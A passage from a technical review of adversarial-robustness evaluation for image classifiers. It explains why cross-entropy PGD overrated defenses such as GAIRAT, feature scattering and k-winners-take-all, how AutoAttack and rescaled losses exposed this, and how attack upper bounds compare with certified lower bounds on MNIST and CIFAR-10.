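| Adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Multiplying the logits weakened the attack on the first two models, as expected if underflow were the explanation. On GAIRAT, it strengthened the attack, lowering measured robust accuracy by almost 10 points and leaving GAIRAT below ordinary adversarial training instead of above it. Running PGD for 200 small steps without rescaling had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so testing with more steps would again not have revealed the problem.

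Multiplying GAIRAT's logits probably helps the attack because the original logits are too similar. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the two wrong classes have weights of 0.33 and 0.27 in the cross-entropy gradient, and the attack pushes toward both almost equally. Multiplying by 10 gives the logits 5, 3 and 1 from the first example. The weights are then 0.117 and 0.016, and the attack concentrates on the class that is easier to reach. Hitaj and colleagues instead describe the result as restoring lost gradients and cite the experiment on Atzmon and colleagues' model in support. But underflow is an unlikely cause for GAIRAT, because Croce and Hein had to divide the logits in that experiment, not multiply them.

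*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) supports this with measurements of the margin between the correct logit and the highest wrong one on attacked training images. With ordinary adversarial training, the margins fell into two clusters, one near zero for difficult images and one at larger values for easy images. With GAIRAT and similar methods, there was a single sharp cluster near zero. The reweighting had mainly lowered the margins of the easy images, without raising those of the difficult ones.

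Small margins are a real weakness as well as an obstacle for the attacker. Suppose that changing every pixel value by at most ε can change the correct class's logit by no more than L_yε and any other logit by no more than Lε. Kanai and colleagues prove that if the margin is at least (L + L_y)ε, no attack within the budget can succeed. A model with small margins can meet this condition only if its logits change very little when the image does. GAIRAT thus made the model easier to fool and made the usual attack less likely to reveal this.

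*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) directly compares methods under AutoAttack, averaging results over five trained WideResNet-32-10 networks for each method.

| Method | PGD, 100 steps | APGD with cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.43% | 49.12% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
| GAIRAT | 58.74% | 55.64% | 45.57% | 40.30% |

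GAIRAT was 9 points ahead under PGD but 8 points behind under AutoAttack. Hitaj and colleagues report that a version trained with additional images kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Carmon and colleagues had already reached 59.53% with extra images and without GAIRAT's reweighting, so it is hard to see a benefit from the reweighting even there.

### Rounding errors short of zero

Most models have logits much closer together than those of the Max-Mahalanobis method. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) argued that rounding also weakens cross-entropy attacks on these models. They wrote in their slides that underflow "can not explain all cases", because the gap between the top two logits is often too small to make the gradient exactly zero.

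The first form of the gradient near the start of this section shows one way this could happen. In single precision, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the gap reaches about 17, but the wrong classes' weights don't round to 0 until it reaches about 104. Between those two gaps, the term (p_y − 1)∇z_y is zero but the others remain, so the attack is still optimized to raise the wrong logits but not to lower the correct one.

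Yu and Xu's remedy is to divide the logits by the current gap between the top two before applying the softmax. The logits 5, 3 and 1, with a gap of 2, and the logits 500, 300 and 100, with a gap of 200, both become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Cross-entropy is then insensitive to scale, like DLR, but still uses every class.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this fixed rule with a scale calculated for each image at every step. While the image is still correctly classified, an untargeted attack multiplies the logits by

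$$c = \frac{t}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}$$

where the denominator is the gap between the top two logits. They choose t to maximize c(1 − p), with p the probability of the top class after rescaling. This expression sets the size of the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes. The worst possible rounding error has a fixed size, so making that part larger makes the error relatively smaller. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the best t is about 1.15, compared with 1 in the earlier rule.

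They tested the losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. The table shows five of their CIFAR-10 models. The AutoAttack figures come from a public leaderboard and can differ slightly from those in the 2020 study.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy (2025) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
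| Carmon and colleagues | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.70% | 59.53% |
| Rice and colleagues | 56.85% | 55.22% | 55.97% | 53.66% | 53.42% |
| Wong and colleagues | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Ding and colleagues | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Rescaling lowered the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' model by 39 points. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models for the maximum norm, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than plain cross-entropy did, and on MNIST by less than 0.3 points more. On the CIFAR-10 models, the newer rule was at most 0.2 points better than the 2023 one. The method works well in practice, since a single run came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 models with a small fraction of the computation.

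Floating-point error is a less certain explanation for the smaller gains. Rescaling also changes the weight of each wrong class, which would alter the attack's direction even with perfect arithmetic. The GAIRAT results show that this alone can matter a lot. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses no exponentials and should avoid most of the rounding problem, yet on Wong and colleagues' model it did no better than plain cross-entropy, while the rescaled loss gained 2 points. Running ordinary cross-entropy in double precision would be a cleaner test, because it greatly reduces rounding errors without changing the class weights.

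Ding and colleagues' model is the clearest exception. Its accuracy stayed at or above 47% under attacks using each of the four losses but fell to 39.76% under AutoAttack, so something other than the size of the logits must have limited the attacks using those losses.

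## When do gradients mislead an attack without vanishing?

An attack can follow the gradients of Ding and colleagues' model, but they often lead to an image that the model still classifies correctly. Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left 50.26% accuracy, and trying nine target classes in turn lowered that to 41.74%. Five of the 13 models with large drops have a much worse form of the same problem. Gradients can also mislead an attack when the network's output is discontinuous or varies randomly between runs.

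### Five defenses that cross-entropy attacks overrated

The table shows the five models, all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The untargeted DLR attack had five restarts.

| Defense | Reported | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with untargeted DLR | APGD with targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 59.12% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% |
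| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 61.30% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model A | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 66.77% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model B | 58.6% | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 64.22% |

Cross-entropy comes within 4 points of the published figure in every row, and the targeted loss then removes another 20 to 40 points.

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) measured the squared length of the loss gradient on unaltered test images. It averaged 395 on an undefended network and 3.8 on an adversarially trained one. They suggested that small gradients might make a network robust, because a gradient-based attack would probably fail on a tiny gradient however many steps it took. This also fairly describes gradient masking, since the loss can still rise steeply a few steps away from an image where its gradient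 is small.

Their method alters each training image with one step toward the most confusing wrong class, and it also alters the label. A normal label gives the correct class a probability of 1. The altered label moves a share of that to the wrong classes, mostly to those to which the network assigns the lowest probabilities. If the network assigns all the wrong classes the same probability, they get equal shares, as in standard label smoothing. With a share of 0.5, the label for a cat picture then becomes 50% cat and about 5.6% for each of the other nine classes.

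The same two researchers then proposed feature scattering. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, wanted to avoid label leaking, in which a network learns to read the correct label from the pattern of the perturbation instead of from the picture. They therefore made the training perturbations without using labels. For a batch of images, let fᵢ be the network's output before the softmax for original image i, and f′ⱼ its output for altered image j. The distance between the two sets is

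$$D = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\left(1 - \cos(f_i, f'_j)\right)$$

where T sets how much of each original to match with each altered image. The minimum gives the cheapest way to match the whole batch. Training takes one gradient step that raises D for all the images together, then teaches the network to label the altered images, with label smoothing of 0.5.

In Zhang and Wang's own results, the choice of loss mattered far more than usual, so a third loss was worth trying. After 100 steps, PGD left feature scattering with 68.6% accuracy using cross-entropy and 60.6% using the Carlini-Wagner loss. The same two attacks differed by only 0.6 points on an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the gap for feature scattering was almost 16 points. Zhang and Wang did check for gradient masking by transferring adversarial examples from other networks, which left at least 79.8% accuracy, but transferred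 attacks are usually weak.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that adversarial interpolation also alters both images and labels. Sensible adversarial training instead stops altering a training image once the loss passes a threshold, for example when the probability of the correct class has fallen to 0.7, so the network rarely learns from images it gets badly wrong. Its inventors, Kim and Wang, later proved in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) that the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for the data, is also the most robust one against an adversary limited in this way. The proof doesn't cover AutoAttack's evaluation of a trained network, because AutoAttack doesn't stop at a threshold and the network isn't the Bayes classifier.

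### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues explain these failures using the margin loss, which is the undivided gap from the Carlini-Wagner attack:

$$L = z_{\max} - z_y, \qquad \nabla_x L = \nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y$$

Here z_max is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The attack can succeed by raising z_max, lowering the correct class's logit z_y, or both. The gradients are imbalanced when one logit's gradient is so much larger than the other's that it decides the attack's direction, even though following the smaller gradient would have worked.

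They illustrate this with a two-class classifier that takes a single input x. The input starts at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. The example below describes their situation with made-up numbers.

| x | Logit of the correct class | Logit of the wrong class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 7 | error |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | correct |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | correct |

Suppose that at x = 0 the correct logit falls by 1.5 for each unit moved to the right, and the wrong logit falls by 0.5. Moving right narrows the gap between them, so the attack moves right and ends at x = 2, where the wrong logit is still lower than the correct one. An attack that maximized only the wrong logit would have moved left and succeeded.

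Something similar happens in real networks. Ma and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on each term of the margin loss separately. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, using only one term made the attack weaker, as expected. On feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible training and a third bilateral model, raising z_max alone worked better than using the whole margin loss. Cross-entropy did about as well as lowering z_y alone, which suggests that it was mostly lowering z_y. For one image they examined, the loss stayed flat in the direction that lowered z_y and rose steeply in the opposite direction, so the attack had to make the network more confident in the right answer before fooling it.

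They also defined a measure of imbalance. It uses only the color values on which the two terms pull in opposite directions. Let r₁ be the total size of the margin gradient over the values where the wrong class's term is stronger, and r₂ the total where the correct class's term is stronger. The gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

A ratio of 1 means the two sides balance. The ratio describes the gradient at one point and doesn't measure robustness. One tested defense had a higher ratio than sensible training but was 11 points more robust.

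Their attack, margin decomposition, uses only one of the margin loss's two terms for its first 20 steps and the full loss for its last 80. It switches to the other term at each restart. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero. They tested 17 defenses and counted six as affected, meaning that this attack reduced accuracy by at least 2 points more than the best of four earlier untargeted attacks.

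| Defense | PGD | Best of the four earlier attacks | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 47.96% | 46.39% | 43.82% |
| Jacobian regularization with one-step adversarial training | 19.36% | 19.36% | 17.32% |

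The evidence is strong for the first four and weaker for the other two. Max-margin training is Ding and colleagues' method, and Ma and colleagues may have swapped its row with the row for another defense, dynamic adversarial training. Their table of untargeted attacks lists a clean accuracy of 84.48% for max-margin training and 84.36% for dynamic training, but their other tables reverse these figures. Croce and Hein's results for Ding and colleagues' model also match the row labeled dynamic training much better. If the rows are swapped, max-margin training missed the cutoff, with a difference of 1.96 points.

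The Jacobian model is the combined version for which Chan and colleagues had reported 46.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. In Ma and colleagues' reimplementation, ordinary PGD had already reduced accuracy to 19.36%, so imbalance explains only the last 2 points. AutoAttack reduced it to 16.55%, far below the 44.45% for standard adversarial training, which the combined version had appeared to beat.

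The first four defenses passed the usual sanity tests. Ma and colleagues found that PGD was more effective than a one-step attack against all four, that it always succeeded with an unlimited perturbation budget, and that it outperformed transferred attacks. Sampling 100,000 random points around each image that had survived PGD found no errors. Running PGD for 400 steps with 100 restarts lowered the interpolation model's accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%.

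A gradient-free attack called SPSA did slightly worse than PGD on all four, which is normal for a model without masking. But SPSA estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly altered images, so the same imbalance can mislead it. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA their two-stage loss, its success rate rose by 11 to 17 points on the three defenses they tried. Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient, and in Croce and Hein's results it beat APGD with cross-entropy on feature scattering, interpolation and bilateral model A. With a better gradient-free attack, the 2019 sanity test would therefore have worked on three of the five models.

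### The effect of label smoothing

Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training had the largest gaps between PGD and margin decomposition, from 22 to 28 points. All three use smoothed or altered labels. Ma and colleagues tested whether this caused the gaps by training the same type of network with and without label smoothing of 0.5.

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
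|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing made the adversarially trained network look almost 6 points more robust to PGD, while its accuracy under the better attack fell slightly. Smoothing also raised the imbalance ratio of both networks, probably because it trains a network to give all the wrong classes the same logit. Those logits then change little when the image changes, so the correct class's term dominates the gradient.

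This is good evidence that label smoothing causes imbalance, but 6 points is far less than the gaps for the three defenses. The ways those defenses alter images probably add to the effect. Sensible training also had a gap of almost 21 points, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its threshold on the correct class's probability, not to smoothed labels.

### Why target classes and huge steps help

Targeting helps most when the wrong classes have nearly equal logits. The wrong class with the highest logit is then a poor guide to which class is easiest to reach, and it may change from one step to the next, which would keep changing the direction of an untargeted attack. Trying nine targets in turn lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points on the five models, compared with 1 to 3 points on most adversarially trained ones.

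But targeting alone isn't enough. Ma and colleagues also ran a targeted attack with small steps and the undivided margin loss, which left the interpolation model with 66.30% robust accuracy, while APGD with targeted DLR reduced it to 37.53%.

Part of the difference probably comes from the division in the DLR loss. Suppose the correct class ranks first and the target second, and let a be the average of the third and fourth logits. Differentiating the targeted loss shows how much weight the attack puts on lowering the correct logit for each unit of weight on raising the target's:

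$$\frac{|\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}_t / \partial z_y|}{|\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}_t / \partial z_t|} = \frac{z_t - a}{z_y - a}$$

For the undivided margin, this ratio is always 1. For the earlier cat picture, with logits of 8, 6, 3 and 1, it is 4/6, or about 0.67. If label smoothing had made the logits 8, 2.2, 2 and 2, it would be 0.2/6, or about 0.03. The attack would then almost ignore the correct class and try to raise the target's logit above those of the other wrong classes. This is close to what Ma and colleagues do deliberately in the first stage of their attack.

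Neither paper tests this explanation, but it fits the results. On bilateral model A, untargeted APGD left about 64% accuracy with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 36.58% with DLR, although the attack was otherwise identical. The two losses gave much closer results on most other models.

The extreme step size of 2ε helps in a different way, by pushing every color value to one edge of its allowed range or the other. PGD therefore jumps between corners of the allowed region, using the gradient at each corner to choose the next. It can't settle in a flat area near the original image, and it keeps the best of the many corners it visits.

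With cross-entropy, raising the step size from ε/10 to 2ε lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points on the five models. With the DLR loss, the same change lowered accuracy on bilateral model B from 61.40% to 38.23%. Adding momentum made the 2ε attack weaker on all five models, perhaps because mixing successive steps leaves many values short of the edges of the allowed range. APGD uses momentum and shortens its steps, which would explain why plain PGD beat it here. Even the best cross-entropy result was 17 to 34 points above AutoAttack's, so using large steps is a poor substitute for using a better loss.

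FAB was the strongest single attack on the sensible model and both bilateral ones. Ma and colleagues found that FAB's early steps, which can go well outside the budget, reduced the imbalance, but that the imbalance tended to return as FAB moved back toward the original image.

### Jumps in the output

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, made gradients unhelpful on purpose. They thought it might be impossible to remove adversarial examples without losing accuracy, so they tried to make them "evasive rather than eliminated". Most networks pass each layer's outputs through a function that sets negative numbers to zero and changes smoothly enough for gradients to work. The k-winners-take-all function instead keeps the k largest outputs of the whole layer and sets the rest to zero:

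$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest outputs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and k is 2. The next layer receives 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the second and third outputs, it receives 5, 0, 3.01 and 0 instead. The next layer uses different weights for these two positions, so its result can jump, which can change the winners in later layers too.

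Between jumps, the network is a linear function with an ordinary gradient. But Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input very probably changes the set of winners. The gradient is therefore correct only in a tiny region around the image and useless beyond it. They argued that training still works because a network has far more weights than inputs and each update adds up the loss over many images, so individual jumps hardly matter.

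The component scores on their CIFAR-10 model look quite different from those of the five defenses above.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four | 18.50% |

FAB did not fool the model on any image. It uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, but here the gradient stops being valid long before the boundary.

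APGD did better, but its result depended heavily on the random starting point. Five restarts with cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 39.99% to 32.38%, whereas on Carmon and colleagues' model they changed accuracy by only 0.27 points. Choosing a target class didn't help, since untargeted DLR with five restarts left accuracy at 31.27%, slightly lower than the targeted version did.

Square Attack compares the scores before and after a large change, so the slope in between doesn't matter. Croce and Hein also ran it with 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 and one, and accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. With so few images, that figure could be off by 2 or 3 points, but the model was clearly much weaker than AutoAttack's 18.50% suggested. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16% with an adaptive attack that smoothed the gradients by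 averaging over many small changes.

Xiao and colleagues checked whether any black-box attack beat their white-box attacks, a standard warning sign of misleading gradients, and found none that did. But their black-box attacks only transferred examples from other networks. On one adversarially trained model, accuracy was 73.4% under a transferred attack and 50.7% under the best white-box attack. A black-box attack that queried the model directly would probably have lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did.

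### Defenses that change at random

Randomized defenses have a similar effect on an attacker, except that the gradient changes even when the image does not. Suppose that raising one pixel's red value increases the loss with an average slope of 1, but each run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the gradient. A single gradient then has the correct sign only about 60% of the time. Averaging 20 independent gradients at each step reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 (4/√20), so the sign is correct about 87% of the time, but each step requires 20 times as much computation.

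The table shows the component scores for five of the randomized CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The Feynman-Kac ensemble, by Wang, Shi and Osher, is named after a formula that expresses the solutions of certain differential equations as averages over random paths.

| Model | Clean accuracy | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with untargeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman-Kac ensemble | 82.39% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 78.61% |
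| ME-Net with adversarial training | 84.9% | 30.1% | 31.9% | not run |
| ME-Net alone | 87.2% | 21.5% | 24.3% | not run |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 11.69% | 15.88% | 79.32% |
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 7.19% | 12.63% | 73.12% |

Square Attack was nearly useless against the Feynman-Kac ensemble. Noise can hide the small improvement from a single square, and Croce and Hein ran only 1,000 iterations. The 2019 test that compares gradient-free and gradient-based attacks would therefore not have flagged this model, even though the model's published accuracy was 5.9 points too high.

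ME-Net tested its defense with an attack that approximated the gradient through the image reconstruction step but did not average over the random choice of which pixels to delete. The attack therefore followed the gradient for one set of deleted pixels, while the next run of the defense deleted a different set. When Tramèr and colleagues added the averaging, robust accuracy fell to 15%, close to AutoAttack's 18.2%. They suspect that the weak attack also made ME-Net's adversarial training less effective, since a network trained on weak adversarial examples doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

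Randomness explains less of the drop for JEM. JEM-0 takes none of the partly random steps toward a more natural image, yet its accuracy still fell by 13.4 points. In the original evaluation, JEM-10, which takes ten of these steps, reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with about 19.8% for JEM-0. Under AutoAttack, JEM-10 reached only 9.92% and JEM-0 6.36%, and even this smaller difference may be overstated because no attack targeted JEM-10 directly.

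FAB's images fail on randomized models because they lie so close to the decision boundary. If the final image gives the wrong class a lead of 0.1, and random noise moves that lead up or down by about 1 on each run, the model will label the image correctly almost half the time. APGD with cross-entropy might build up a lead of 3, which the noise would rarely undo.

If each FAB image had a 50% chance of being misclassified, JEM-10 would have kept about 45% accuracy, half its clean accuracy, but it kept 63.07%. FAB probably also favors changes that succeeded by chance, because it saves the smallest change that has ever caused an error. On a randomized model, that is often a change that would usually fail if tried again.

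### What caused the 13 large drops

The component scores suggest the following main causes for the 13 deterministic models that lost more than 10 points.

| Likely main cause | Number | Models | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak original attack | 4 | Both ensemble-diversity models, hidden-space separation, Jacobian regularization | 0.00% to 1.02% |
| Failure of the cross-entropy loss | 3 | Both Max-Mahalanobis models, Taghanaki and colleagues' model | 0.00% to 43.48% |
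| Gradients in a misleading direction | 5 | Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible training, both bilateral models | 26.93% to 36.64% |
| Discontinuous output | 1 | k-winners-take-all | 18.50% |

This count is inferred from how each model fared under the different attacks. Croce and Hein did not publish one, and some models fit two causes. A better run of ordinary PGD would have accounted for about two thirds of the drop for Taghanaki and colleagues' model, so it could also go in the first row. Hidden-space separation had both somewhat misleading gradients and a weak original attack. For k-winners-take-all, APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts accounts for about 59% of the drop, despite the jumps.

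Plain PGD with cross-entropy and a step size of 2ε pushed all five models with misleading gradients below their reported accuracy, but this accounts for only 12% to 26% of each model's total drop.

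## Why can a standard attack refute a claim but not confirm one?

A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right label to every allowed version of that image. A single allowed version with a wrong label disproves this, but failing to find one proves very little, because the search may have missed it. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about PGD, and it applies equally to all four attacks in AutoAttack.

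No attack can test every allowed version of an image. In an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 color values take up to 17 levels. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of the image, while AutoAttack makes about 9,700 network passes per image.

### Every attack gives an upper bound

The true robust accuracy R is the share of test images on which no allowed change causes an error. For n images x_i with correct labels y_i,

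$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

Here B_ε(x_i) is the set of allowed versions of image i, including the original, and the bracket equals 1 if the classifier f labels x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If f mislabels any version in the set, the minimum is 0.

An attack checks only some members of each set. Every image that it breaks is truly not robust, but some of the survivors may not be robust either. Accuracy under any attack is therefore at least R. Adding a second attack can remove survivors but can't bring any back, so if A₁ is the accuracy under the first attack and A₁₂ the accuracy under both,

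$$R \le A_{12} \le A_1$$

Suppose a paper claims 60% robust accuracy. If AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 40%, the claim is false, however weak AutoAttack is. If accuracy under AutoAttack is 60%, the true robust accuracy could still be anything from 0% to 60%.

When two people attack the same model on the same images at the same budget, the lower accuracy is the better bound on the model's robustness. For example, the k-winners-take-all model's score rose slightly after Croce and Hein replaced some attacks between the two versions of their study, so the earlier 17.99% remained the better bound.

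### What a refutation needs

Croce and Hein call an altered image an adversarial example if the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong class, the image is at most ε away from the original, and it is still a valid input. The last condition rules out raising a color value from 250 to 258, for example, because the scale ends at 255. The classifier must also label the original image correctly.

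Anyone with the model can check all this with one or two passes through the network and a subtraction, without trusting the attack or knowing how it works. A bug in the attack usually makes it miss adversarial examples, and if it produces an invalid one, the check will catch it. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses and offered their adversarial examples to each defense's authors. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

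Refuting a claimed robust accuracy takes many adversarial examples, because each one shows only that the model fails on one image. Feature scattering had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6%, or 6,060 of the 10,000 test images. The model already mislabeled 1,002 images without any attack, so refuting the claim required adversarial examples for at least 2,939 more, and AutoAttack found them for 5,334.

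The refutation must also match the claim in other ways:

- **The model.** The altered images have to fool the complete defense, but they can come from anywhere. Images made to fool JEM-0 are therefore a fair test of JEM-10. A retrained copy is weaker evidence, because strictly speaking the original network could have been better.
- **The data.** A result on 1,000 test images can differ by chance from a result on all 10,000.
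- **The budget.** An attack with a larger budget than the claim's has gone too far. Qin and colleagues' low figure for TRADES has this problem, though the excess is so small that it probably made little difference.

The original papers' claims are also somewhat ambiguous. "60.6% under this particular PGD attack" can be an accurate measurement, and AutoAttack doesn't contradict it. AutoAttack refutes the broader claim that the model keeps 60.6% accuracy against any attacker with full access to the model and the same perturbation budget. Papers that claim white-box robustness are making this broader claim, even when their tables report only the narrower one.

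### Randomized models

A single error doesn't refute a robustness claim about a randomized model, whose answers vary between runs. If the model labels an unaltered image correctly 90% of the time, five runs will include at least one error 41% of the time. The claim therefore has to be about an average. Robust accuracy is the probability of a correct label, averaged over images, when the attacker has altered each image in the most damaging way allowed. An attacker who can resubmit an image until the model errs is stronger, so success in that setting doesn't refute a claim about one attempt.

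Combining several attacks is also harder. For each test image, Croce and Hein kept the altered version that fooled the model most often in five runs, which can overstate the attacks' success. Suppose two attacks each produce an image that fools the model half the time. The image that does better over five runs will have fooled the model in about 62% of them on average, although its real success rate is still 50%. Scoring the chosen image on fresh runs would remove this bias, but their description doesn't make clear whether they did so.

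For most of the randomized models this can't matter much, because a single attack brought them far below their reported accuracy. The effect on the Feynman-Kac ensemble is less clear, because the best single attack brought it 2.7 points below its reported accuracy and choosing between attacks lowered it another 3.3. The reported accuracy was still too high, but the evidence for the first 2.7 points of the drop is stronger than for the other 3.3.

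### Proofs give a lower bound

An attack can't show that a model is robust, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an image can alter its label. The share of test images for which it succeeds is the certified accuracy C, and since every proved image is truly robust,

$$C \le R \le A$$

where A is the accuracy under attack.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range each color value can take and works out the range of every number in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest logit in the correct class's final range is above the highest logit in every other class's range, the method certifies the image.

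The ranges are usually too wide because the method treats numbers as independent when they aren't. Suppose an input lies between 0.2 and 0.8, two units in the network both copy it, and the gap between the top two logits is the first copy minus the second plus 0.1. The copies are always equal, so the gap is always 0.1 and the label can't change. But the method uses only each copy's range, so it calculates that the gap could be as low as 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.5 and fails to certify the image, even though it is robust.

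So a failed proof is no better evidence than a failed attack. Zhang and colleagues ran three verifiers on a small MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. Interval bound propagation, which they had also used to train the network, certified 89.32% of images. CROWN, a method that usually gives tighter bounds, certified 34.74%, and a third method certified 2.23%. All three figures are correct lower bounds on the same network's robust accuracy, but only the highest is useful.

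Zhang and colleagues then trained networks with a mixture of interval bounds and CROWN. One of these networks ranked first among the nine MNIST models in the 2020 study. Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The 10,000 test images divide as follows.

| Status at a budget of 0.3 | Images |
|---|---|
| Mislabeled without any change | 162 |
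| Labeled correctly, but fooled by AutoAttack | 442 |
| Undecided | 64 |
| Proved robust | 9,332 |

The true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. A better attack might break some of the 64 undecided images, and a better verifier might certify others, but if the verifier has no bugs, the other 9,332 have no adversarial examples within this budget. Even this model's reported accuracy of 96.38% was too high, exceeding the upper bound by 242 images.

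Square Attack did most of the work of narrowing the range. Targeted APGD alone left 94.88%, which would have left 156 images undecided.

### How large the gap is on CIFAR-10

Most robust models have no useful certificate. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two MNIST networks of the same design at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The one trained to be certifiable kept 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.98% certified. The adversarially trained one kept 93.83% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Their AutoAttack results are nearly the same, but the first network is proven to be at least 93.98% robust, while no proof rules out zero for the second.

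A complete verifier, one that would always reach the right answer given enough time, can have many cases to check. Once you know which hidden units in an ordinary network are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and easy to analyze. When units could be either, the verifier considers both possibilities, and thirty such units can produce about a billion combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but De Palma (*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, 2026) still had to stop after 600 seconds per image.

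The table shows results from both 2026 papers on CIFAR-10. Each "certifiable" network learned partly from an adversarially trained network of the same design.

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma, certifiable | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| Melis and colleagues (2026), certifiable | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| De Palma, adversarially trained | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
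| De Palma, certifiable | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| Melis and colleagues (2026), certifiable | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| De Palma, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

At 8/255, accuracy under attack exceeds proven accuracy by only about 1 point for the certifiable networks, but by the full 41.62 points for the adversarially trained one. De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images for the adversarially trained networks, but the rest are unlikely to give very different results.

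The certifiable networks give up a lot of accuracy to make proofs possible. At 8/255, De Palma's network correctly labels 23 percentage points fewer of the unaltered images than the adversarially trained one. The accuracy researchers can prove for CIFAR-10 models is also still much lower than the accuracy they can measure under attack. The highest certified accuracy at this budget in Melis and colleagues' 2026 comparison is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network designed so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs. Under AutoAttack in 2020, Mądry and colleagues' model kept 44.04% accuracy and Carmon and colleagues' model kept 59.53%.

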